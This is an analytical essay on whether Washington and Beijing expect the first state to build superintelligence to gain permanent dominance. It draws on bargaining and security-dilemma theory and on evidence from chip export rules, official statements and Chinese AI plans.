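Suppose each side has an 80 percent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 30 percent chance if it is attacked first, so the advantage of attacking first is 0.5. If each side would lose 0.2 of the value at stake by fighting, their combined losses are only 0.4, and every possible settlement tempts someone to attack. If each would lose 0.3, the combined losses are 0.6, and some settlements hold. In an AI agreement, the counterpart of attacking first is breakout. A government that holds the winner-take-all expectation thinks the advantage of breaking out first is close to 1.

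Fearon describes two other commitment problems, and both apply to AI. First, a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to use it later, so its declining rival may fear the peace it will have to accept more than it fears an attack. This fear can also be a motive for war, a danger that the LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes as significant. Second, the thing under negotiation may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, largely because it believed he would use them to press for more. Similarly, a state that gives up part of its AI lead gives up some of the power it would use to enforce the rest of the agreement.

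Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to rule out peace on its own. European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first in July 1914, but he finds none who thought it alone made peace impossible, since they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more plausibly reduce the number of workable settlements and so make other disputes harder to resolve. This is a good reason to doubt that the winner-take-all expectation makes agreement impossible, but the evidence from 1914 is limited because nobody has yet lived at peace with superintelligence.

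### The security dilemma

In Fearon's commitment problems, the two states understand each other's aims perfectly and still cannot rely on each other. The security dilemma usually involves doubt about those aims. Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), describes how policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. One state arms out of fear, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that its fear was justified. States that want only security can end up in a costly competition, or even at war.

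Jervis expects cooperation to be easier when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others. If states expect the winner to take all, both the loss and the gain look larger. He also thinks the security dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with AI, because a data center looks much the same whether its owner plans to train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

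If the United States and China merely misread each other, openness and reassurance could help a lot. Fearon thinks it farfetched that two states in a pure stag hunt would fail to cooperate, since they could talk. Thomas Schelling, the Cold War strategist, was less confident and suggested that coordination could fail because each side fears that the other is afraid. If the difficulty is a commitment problem, even perfect understanding is not enough, and the parties have to make breakout less likely to succeed or less rewarding when it does.

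### Could American racing start a Chinese race?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the security dilemma to the present. They argue that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence but may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. An American effort to win could then push China into racing.

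They rely mostly on the absence of signs of a race. They find less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no obvious sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and attributes the story that China is seeking lasting dominance almost entirely to US-associated actors. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

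This evidence supports a modest claim better than a strong one. A secret program would not show up in public conduct, most of the sources Rendall and colleagues cite on China's behavior date from 2025, and Washington tightened its chip rules again in November. They also have no case in which an American move demonstrably caused Beijing to speed up. But their mechanism requires very little, since the repeated game shows that China could start racing without ever coming to believe that the winner takes all.

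One proposal is for the United States to share AI safety research, partly to signal that it does not want a race. Washington set a precedent during the Cold War by giving Moscow information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so the United States should give up little by sharing this research.

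### The case for staying ahead

Many American strategists draw the opposite conclusion. If the leader holds back, the follower gets a chance to overtake it, which may tempt even a government that was not planning to race. Aschenbrenner adds that a healthy lead allows the leader to be cautious, because it can use some of that lead for safety work and negotiate from strength.

Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan requires China to accept an American superintelligence without attacking first, and then to give in to pressure or be defeated with tolerable damage. It also requires Washington to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. These are serious objections to racing, but they do not show that Beijing would reciprocate American restraint.

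Gan makes the overtaking argument precise. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower would through its own research alone, it will eventually lose its lead unless it reaches the finish first. But diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less to learn. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

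The 12-month figure is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan infers from it that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, which nobody has measured directly. The model also has the follower advance at full speed whenever the leader pauses alone, so it can't be used to test whether American restraint would make China less eager to race.

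### What evidence would separate the two views

If Chinese developers slow down when American companies publish less or restrict access to their models, their progress depends heavily on diffusion, and the United States could ease off for some time without losing its lead. If they keep their pace, the argument that China would overtake the United States if it eased off is much stronger.

The timing of Beijing's decisions would help establish its motives. If Rendall and colleagues are right, Chinese state funding, secrecy and central control over AI laboratories will increase after the US moves to race, and perhaps level off when it eases up. If they instead increase steadily whatever the US does, or jump when it holds back, American racing is probably not the cause.

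China's efforts to catch up might not show whether it wanted parity or dominance. In the cooperative outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm that is behind always races until it draws level, and both firms hold back only after that. China could therefore race for years with either aim. The United States would learn which one only after the gap had closed, which would be too late if its safety depended on its lead.

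Both views could also be partly right. American restraint might lower V by weakening Beijing's belief that the winner takes all, but raise q by improving Beijing's chance of a successful breakout. In the repeated game, the agreement would survive a rise in q from 0.15 to 0.40 if V fell from 100 to 50, but not if V stayed at 100.

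## What Washington believes

American officials' constant talk about the AI race is the weakest evidence of what they believe, because speeches are easy to give and the speaker usually wants something from the audience. Strategies and official recommendations are stronger evidence, because several people or offices normally have to agree on the text, though governments often publish plans they never carry out. The best evidence is what a government pays for or gives up, since officials rarely accept a large loss for a claim they don't believe.

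Even when an act requires sacrifice, the motive behind it can be unclear. Washington might restrict chip sales because it thinks the first state to build superhuman AI will dominate forever, or because it wants to stay a year or two ahead of a military rival. An act supports the first explanation only if a government that didn't expect a winner-take-all outcome would probably have acted differently.

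When American officials speak of winning, they could mean any of these:

- *Permanent dominance.* The United States builds superhuman AI first and no rival ever recovers. A government with this aim would try to deny China computing power of every kind and wouldn't trade it away for revenue or goodwill.
- *Market share.* Most of the world runs on American chips, models and standards. A government with this aim would sell widely, perhaps even to China.
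- *Ordinary primacy.* The United States stays ahead and expects to keep working at it. A government with this aim would sell older chips and hold back the newest.

### Believers in the Biden administration

The best evidence that American officials have held the full belief comes from Joe Biden's presidency. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how senior officials grew worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three ideas became popular in policy circles: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Together these ideas imply that the contest will soon be decided permanently, whereas any one of them alone would leave room for patience.

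Some of the people involved had direct links to the research that produced these ideas. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, before working on technology policy in the White House. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who also advised the White House on technology, came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to the subject of China, and that the team calculated every move to keep China from beating the United States on AI.

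In October 2022 the administration also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, at some cost. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review) that they drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will and, by his own estimate, have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

But the controls came a month before ChatGPT, and so before the surge of concern about AGI that Transformer describes. Washington's stated reasons for them were largely military, including the use of chips in supercomputers that model weapons. A government concerned only about Chinese missiles could also have imposed them.

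The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 fits the winner-take-all belief better. It would have limited chip exports to most of the world and controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. This treated the most capable models as prizes to guard. Biden left office days later, and nobody enforced the rule.

### A Manhattan Project on paper

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further. Its 2024 report recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (quoted in Rendall et al.). The analogy implies that AGI, like the atomic bomb, is something one country can have while its rival does not.

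The Commission has no money to start such a program, and the military's AI budget in those years was far too small for one. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That was far short of the fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending that an earlier commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had called for in 2021. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American economic output, which would now be more than $100 billion a year.

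Washington's small AI budget is only weak evidence that it doesn't expect AI to be winner-take-all. American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, so a government that did expect this could leave the spending to them.

### What Trump means by winning

On September 13, 2026, a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down, as several of its leaders had just urged. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep that lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

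Trump soon posted the line on social media as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026) dates the post to September 21, but Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times article from September 14, so he may have posted it twice. He went further at a White House event on September 29, saying that the race will have only a winner and a loser and that he doubted anyone could come second, according to *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets.

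Six weeks later he did allow for a second place. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want regulation to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). That wording presumably allows for a close second place, from which a country can recover.

Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), a partisan site's account of the interview, adds that Trump thought the United States would be at "an unbelievable disadvantage" if China had the technology and it did not. He said China was one year behind, a figure also reported in The Insider's *Трамп признал, что его депортационная политика оказалась слишком жесткой*. Freedom Bunker also quotes Trump as saying that racing China makes the risk worthwhile, but Reuters' account suggests that this was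 the interviewer's question.

These remarks imply a high W, the earlier model's term for the loss from finishing second. They don't clearly imply a W of 1, and none of them mentions permanence. Trump, for instance, calls all AI "super intelligence" and talks about it as an existing industry in which the United States is ahead but could still fall behind. On November 19 he told the APEC summit that "we just invented SI" and that the United States leads the world in it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner use the word for a future event that could settle the contest.

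Trump's refusal to slow down is also poor evidence that he thinks the winner takes all, because he doubts that racing poses a serious danger of catastrophe. He told CBS that the risk is "not nearly as real" as people say, and he credited the Justice Department with keeping it under control. Someone who thinks racing is fairly safe can justify it with a modest prize, without valuing victory above everything.

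In the same APEC speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. He had already rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the United Nations in September. His usual reason is that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

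This does not necessarily rule out a deal with Beijing alone. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of Trump's meeting with Xi that day, cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Yet at the start of October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) had reported that he opposed such cooperation. His views on guardrails change too often for any single remark to show what agreement he would sign.

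### The American technology stack

Several of Trump's advisers have rejected the idea that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. On this view, the United States wins by selling its technology abroad. Sacks has argued that Chinese AI should also run on American chips, because refusing to sell them encourages China to build its own.

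The administration's main strategy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", which sounds like the winner-take-all expectation. But most of the plan is about removing regulation, building data centers faster and getting American technology adopted at home and abroad. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, likewise found the administration more skeptical about AGI than Biden's, though its rhetoric about China remained zero-sum.

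This policy continues. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains.

The skepticism may have weakened since 2025. Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands* describes officials in August 2026 who warned that Chinese laboratories were closing the gap quickly, partly by stealing American intellectual property, and who were considering a ban on Chinese models. These officials were more worried about China than Sacks had been. But if they feared that China could catch up this quickly, they evidently didn't think that leads in AI had been permanent so far.

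### The chip rule and the Blackwell remark

The day after the declaration, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot legally buy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

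A supplier now needs a license to provide chips that it knows will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about the combined power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a small fraction of what a leading American laboratory uses to train a model, so the rule covers much more than frontier training. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

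If Washington cared only about market share, it would have avoided this rule. The rule makes American chips harder to sell and burdens Singapore, which had signed the declaration one day earlier. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days before Trump met Xi.

The rule is still milder than a firm believer in winner-take-all would want. It requires a license but does not ban American chips, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says the government will review applications case by case. The rule also formally cancels Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

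The rule's timing also has an ordinary explanation. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid a scandal linked to Megaspeed, a customer suspected of helping to divert chips to China, and Commerce faced criticism for not having blacklisted Megaspeed. (Huang has since returned to his job.) The department called the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, and officials could want to close a loophole without holding any theory about superhuman AI.

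That same week Trump told Fox News that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China "in two years or three years", once it had something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. His administration had already allowed sales of the older H200. He later said again that he wanted to keep Blackwell from rivals for now but would accept sales of older chips, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Want To Protect Our Geniuses'*.

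| Act | Permanent dominance | Market share | Ordinary primacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring licenses for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies | Fits, though an outright ban would fit better | Does not fit | Fits |
| Allowing H200 sales to China | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Keeping Blackwell from China now but selling it in two or three years | Fits only if the race will be over by then | Fits the later sale but not the delay | Fits |
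| Cancelling the control on model weights | Does not fit, but nobody enforced the control | Fits | Little bearing |

Trump's stated reason for eventually selling Blackwells to China, in the table's third row, was that the chip would be obsolete. He seems to imagine a race with no end, in which the United States stays a generation or two ahead and sells what it no longer needs to protect. This would be reckless if the next few years decided everything, because older chips still add to China's total computing power. The best argument for reading Trump as a believer is that someone who expected superhuman AI by 2028 could also sell Blackwells to a defeated China in 2029 without worrying, but Trump did not give that reason.

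His treatment of the summit suggests the same. When a reporter asked about divisions in his administration over chip limits, he said "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. American media reported that he had put off tougher measures. If he thought that computing power would decide who dominates the world permanently, he would have little reason to delay them to avoid insulting China.

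The administration also labelled Anthropic, one of the leading US AI laboratories, a security risk and barred it from government work, though a federal judge later ruled this illegal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. A government that expected the first superhuman AI to settle the contest would want to work closely with its best developers, but it might also be quicker to punish one it didn't trust.

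### How far the industry created the race story

Technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China for years, often while asking the government for something. Transformer gives many examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Later, OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. Palantir and Scale AI, which called for more military spending on AI to counter China, won large Pentagon contracts.

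Trump has used the argument for domestic purposes. In November 2025 he said that China could "easily catch" the United States unless Congress replaced state AI laws with one federal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025).

The investigation draws on *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who include the investigation's author. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work when they discuss the race story. These sources therefore count for less than independent ones would. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), financed think tanks that shaped Biden's policy.

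The companies have a serious case. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the companies did not invent Chinese ambition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. OpenAI presents the contest as one between democratic and authoritarian AI. Transformer accepts that some people who tell this story sincerely believe it, and the story could be true even if companies profit from it.

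Lobbying has been persistent and the government often uses the lobbyists' language, but the record doesn't show that officials would have thought differently without it. Sometimes the lobbying failed. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

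Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight chip controls so that China cannot catch up, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Belief in the race doesn't by itself explain which of them the government listens to. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk backed a slower pace, though some of them had earlier promoted the race to Washington. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and kept racing.

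### Different answers in different offices

The current White House most likely takes "winning" to mean ordinary primacy, with market share as a large part of it. Trump thinks second place would be very bad, but his chip policy makes sense only if the race goes on for years.

His departments weigh the two aims differently. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed Commerce to issue it. Shortly before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Analysts cited by HeadTopics see this more as a power struggle between the two camps than a disagreement about China. Bessent is the official who most clearly wants to preserve the American lead, and he also speaks for the administration on the AI dialogue with Beijing and negotiates there about shared risks.

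Congress is stricter about chips than the president. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have brought their AI Overwatch Act, which would block Blackwell sales to China, into the final talks on the annual defense bill. The MATCH Act, introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. A belief in permanent dominance could explain both bills, but so could the older and more common wish to deny a military rival good equipment. Of the official texts, only the Commission's recommendation presents AGI itself as the goal of the competition.

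Washington's view changed abruptly in January 2025, when an administration with some convinced believers in winner-take-all AI gave way to one whose AI advisers mostly did not believe in it. Washington could change back when Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Beijing would have to consider whether the next president will still want to keep an agreement that Trump signs.

Beijing also has to judge American intentions partly from public statements, which are more extreme than the policy. At a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line about "global dominance" had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

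## What Beijing believes

Outsiders have much less evidence of what Beijing believes about AI than of what Washington believes. The evidence consists of a few plans and speeches, state media summaries of what leaders told each other, and the record of what the government funds. These sources show that China's leaders want to lead the world in AI and see a benefit in being early, but not that they expect whichever state first builds superhuman AI to gain an irreversible advantage.

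Analysts mostly argue about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI, rather than whether it expects the winner to take all. A government can want AGI without expecting that. China, for example, built an atomic bomb and a space station long after other countries had, because it wanted its own.

### Diffusion or AGI

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (September 2025) calls the story of a US–China race to AGI misleading. It describes a Chinese strategy built around long-term development, while American companies pursue superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) similarly argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. It names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as two exceptions who talk about AGI as a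 turning point.

The best evidence for this reading is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The plan aims to integrate AI into six areas of the economy and society, with adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) notes that the plan mentions neither competition nor the United States, although it came out just after the American plan that opened with "global dominance".

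Officials still talk this way. At a recent press conference, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, named mining, work at heights and disaster response as priorities for AI, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Local governments set similar goals. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets 2030 targets of over 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents and a core AI industry worth 250 billion yuan.

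The adoption figures are somewhat suspect. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in December 2026 that the planning agency puts AI's "penetration rate" in key industries above 80 percent, while the industry ministry says a little over 30 percent of large industrial companies use it. The two agencies are probably measuring different things. But the targets still show what Chinese officials expect their superiors to judge them on.

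*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, makes the opposing case that the Communist Party is pursuing AGI and diffusion together. It argues that deployment brings growth and political support, and that frontier research brings general AI that China controls itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agrees that China is doing both, and adds that the state is backing several technical routes to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired AI, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. This still seems right, since in December the industry ministry promised more support for brain-inspired AI and for world models, which predict how an environment will change.

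Jamestown's best example of state-backed AGI research is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city government and two national ministries backed its founding in 2020, and its stated task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither Jamestown nor CSET denies that diffusion is a priority, and American Affairs says the central government hasn't yet settled on any single approach. Backing several routes is weak evidence about urgency either way, since the Manhattan Project also tried several methods of enriching uranium at once. More importantly, Jamestown mostly describes AGI as something China wants to own and control. That would be a reason to refuse any agreement that left the United States as the only holder, but not to break one that let both countries keep frontier AI.

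### What the official texts say

The oldest of the main texts comes closest to the winner-take-all expectation. The State Council's *New Generation AI Development Plan* (2017) sets out to build China's "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI, and calls AI a new focus of international competition. "First-mover advantage" expresses the first of the belief's three claims, that being first matters, but doesn't imply that the advantage is decisive or permanent.

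Xi used similar language with the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. In October 2018 he called AI an important lever for winning the "initiative" (主动权) in global technological competition. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, he urged them to 占领先机、赢得优势, roughly "get in early and gain an advantage". The word 先机 refers to an opening that goes to whoever moves early. Jamestown translates the phrase as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", which sounds a lot like Bostrom, but nothing in the Chinese means "decisive". Later in the same article, Jamestown uses a closer translation, "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage".

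The central government's clearest reference to AGI came after Jamestown published. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, tells officials to "explore" paths for developing AGI. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. "Explore" is also cautious compared with the plan's instructions to "accelerate" breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies and to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. A government that expected AGI to decide everything would be unlikely to reserve its most competitive language for industry. Still, the clause supports Jamestown better than most of the evidence it had in 2025, because it comes from a national plan and uses the term "AGI".

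In his speeches, Xi treats AI as a very large technological change, but not as the last one. Speaking to foreign delegates in Shanghai in July 2026, he compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi (2026), in *Full text*). A speech like that is partly diplomacy. But according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*, he had made much the same comparison to his own ministers in January, likening AI to the industrial revolution and the early internet and grouping it with quantum computing and biotechnology. His consistency across the two audiences makes it more likely that he means it.

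Chinese leaders often blame the country's defeats in the nineteenth century on its failure to industrialize, so the comparison makes second place sound harmful. They also know that China eventually caught up, so the history they teach implies a high W but not a permanent loss.

In late 2026 official texts began to discuss the idea that AI could speed up its own development, which could change this picture. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released in September, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, according to Mint's *AI race*. In mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) could produce AI that has its own goals and threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*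 (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage depends on a fast takeoff, or intelligence explosion. A government that expects one could conclude that it must get there first, or that nobody should. *Qiushi* put more weight on the danger. But Beijing has not accepted all of the American warnings. It dismissed some of September's alarm as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

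### One Chinese term with two meanings

Much of this dispute is about the meaning of 通用人工智能, which translators usually render as "artificial general intelligence". The first two characters, 通用, mean "general-purpose" or "for general use", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". The term can therefore mean human-level AGI, or just AI that handles many tasks, as ChatGPT does, rather than only one, such as recognizing faces.

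Qian thinks that reading Beijing's use of 通用人工智能 in the looser sense of "general-purpose AI" was safe in 2017 but no longer is. She cites the five-year plan, which tells officials to explore paths to 通用人工智能 and, in the next sentence, to develop 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) alongside models for particular industries. If the first term meant only general-purpose AI, there would be little reason to list the two separately.

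Jamestown doesn't distinguish between the two terms. It cites a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry as a sign that AGI had become central to industrial strategy, but the phrase it quotes is about general-purpose large models. It also quotes a passage containing 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan, then contradicts itself by saying that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term. None of the phrases it quotes from the AI Plus plan contains the term.

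The term also means different things to different users. The Beijing institute uses it to mean human-like intelligence. Inner Mongolia's 2023 通用人工智能 competition drew more than 120 companies, but it was about applications, so many entrants were probably building ordinary business software. How often the term appears in Chinese documents is therefore weak evidence of how badly Beijing wants AGI.

Even when Chinese researchers do mean AGI, their idea of it often differs from that of American laboratories. In debates about AI, Americans commonly describe AGI as a threshold after which software improves itself rapidly and whoever crosses it first gains a decisive lead. Many prominent Chinese scientists think general intelligence needs a body, or at least experience of the physical world. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session. He thinks AGI must not only process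 data but also sense its surroundings, including human society, act in them and adjust to what it finds.

In a negotiation, a Chinese official who agreed to limit 通用人工智能 might think the promise covered every large chatbot, or mainly robots, while the American side thought it covered a system that doesn't exist yet. An agreement that limited measurable abilities or computing power would avoid some of this confusion.

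### Eddie Wu and the self-improving machine

Some Chinese executives talk about AI much more like American executives than the Chinese government does. In September 2025, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) said that AGI was now a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, by which he meant superintelligence in the strict sense rather than AI in general.

Jamestown cites this as a sign that "the Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. That inference goes too far, because Wu runs a company that sells cloud computing and so has commercial reasons to predict enormous demand for AI. His plan for Alibaba's own model also fits poorly with a winner-take-all contest between states, since he wants it to become an open "Android for the AI era", a platform on which other companies build.

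Wu also thinks AI could come to improve itself. He argues that existing data, however plentiful, contains only what people have already expressed. As AI spreads into the physical world, he expects it to learn from the results of its own actions and to get the chance to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data and upgrade its own design.

Qian finds versions of this idea across the Chinese industry. The fullest version combines a model that handles language and images with a world model, which predicts what an action will do. A robot then carries out the action, and the result goes back into training. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu (Z.ai), described such a loop shortly before the company went public, so his description may have been partly a sales pitch.

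American laboratories mostly expect a different loop, in which AI writes the code and runs the research for the next AI. That loop could complete a cycle in months, because software can run many experiments at once. A loop that depends on robots has to wait for physical events, and Qian expects it to close far more slowly. Someone who expects progress to depend on robots has less reason to think that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

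But Chinese companies are also working on the faster loop. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system fed records of its own work back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Both claims are the developers' own, and neither developer mentioned recursive self-improvement, the usual term for AI that improves itself without human help. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI.

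By November 2026 some Chinese companies were talking openly about recursive self-improvement. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect human-level AI but not something far beyond it, though Wu would be an exception.

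It is harder to tell how much of this reaches the leadership. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious" and thinks the scientists are slowly gaining influence. The five-year plan lists multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm AI in the same sentence as AGI, which matches how several of the scientists describe the path to AGI. Zheng's briefing is stronger evidence than this similarity in wording, because it shows that the Politburo has heard the argument directly. American Affairs also says there are new reasons to think that Party officials take superintelligence seriously, but its only citation for this is Qian's article, so it isn't separate evidence. Other influential people in China advise against chasing AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argues that China should use AI on practical development problems and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans.

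### Money, chips and provinces

A government that expected AI to bring a decisive advantage soon would probably spend as much as it could, gather scarce chips in one or two places, and buy every good chip on the market. Beijing has done little of this in public.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund began with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion. At the start of 2026, four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, according to Brookings. The Bank of China has promised a further 1 trillion yuan, about $137 billion, but this is for the whole AI industry, from chips to applications.

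Washington's small AI budget was weak evidence of its beliefs, because American companies were already paying for the race. Chinese companies have much less money, so a Chinese government that wanted to win a sprint would have to pay for more of it itself. Beijing's restraint in spending is therefore somewhat better evidence of what it believes than Washington's was.

The money is also scattered across cities and provinces. Hangzhou is setting up a $13 billion fund, larger than the national fund's initial capital. Local governments compete for AI companies with vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with cheap hydroelectricity, has more than 50 data centers. American Affairs estimates their combined AI capacity at about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the capacity of xAI's Colossus data center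 in Memphis.

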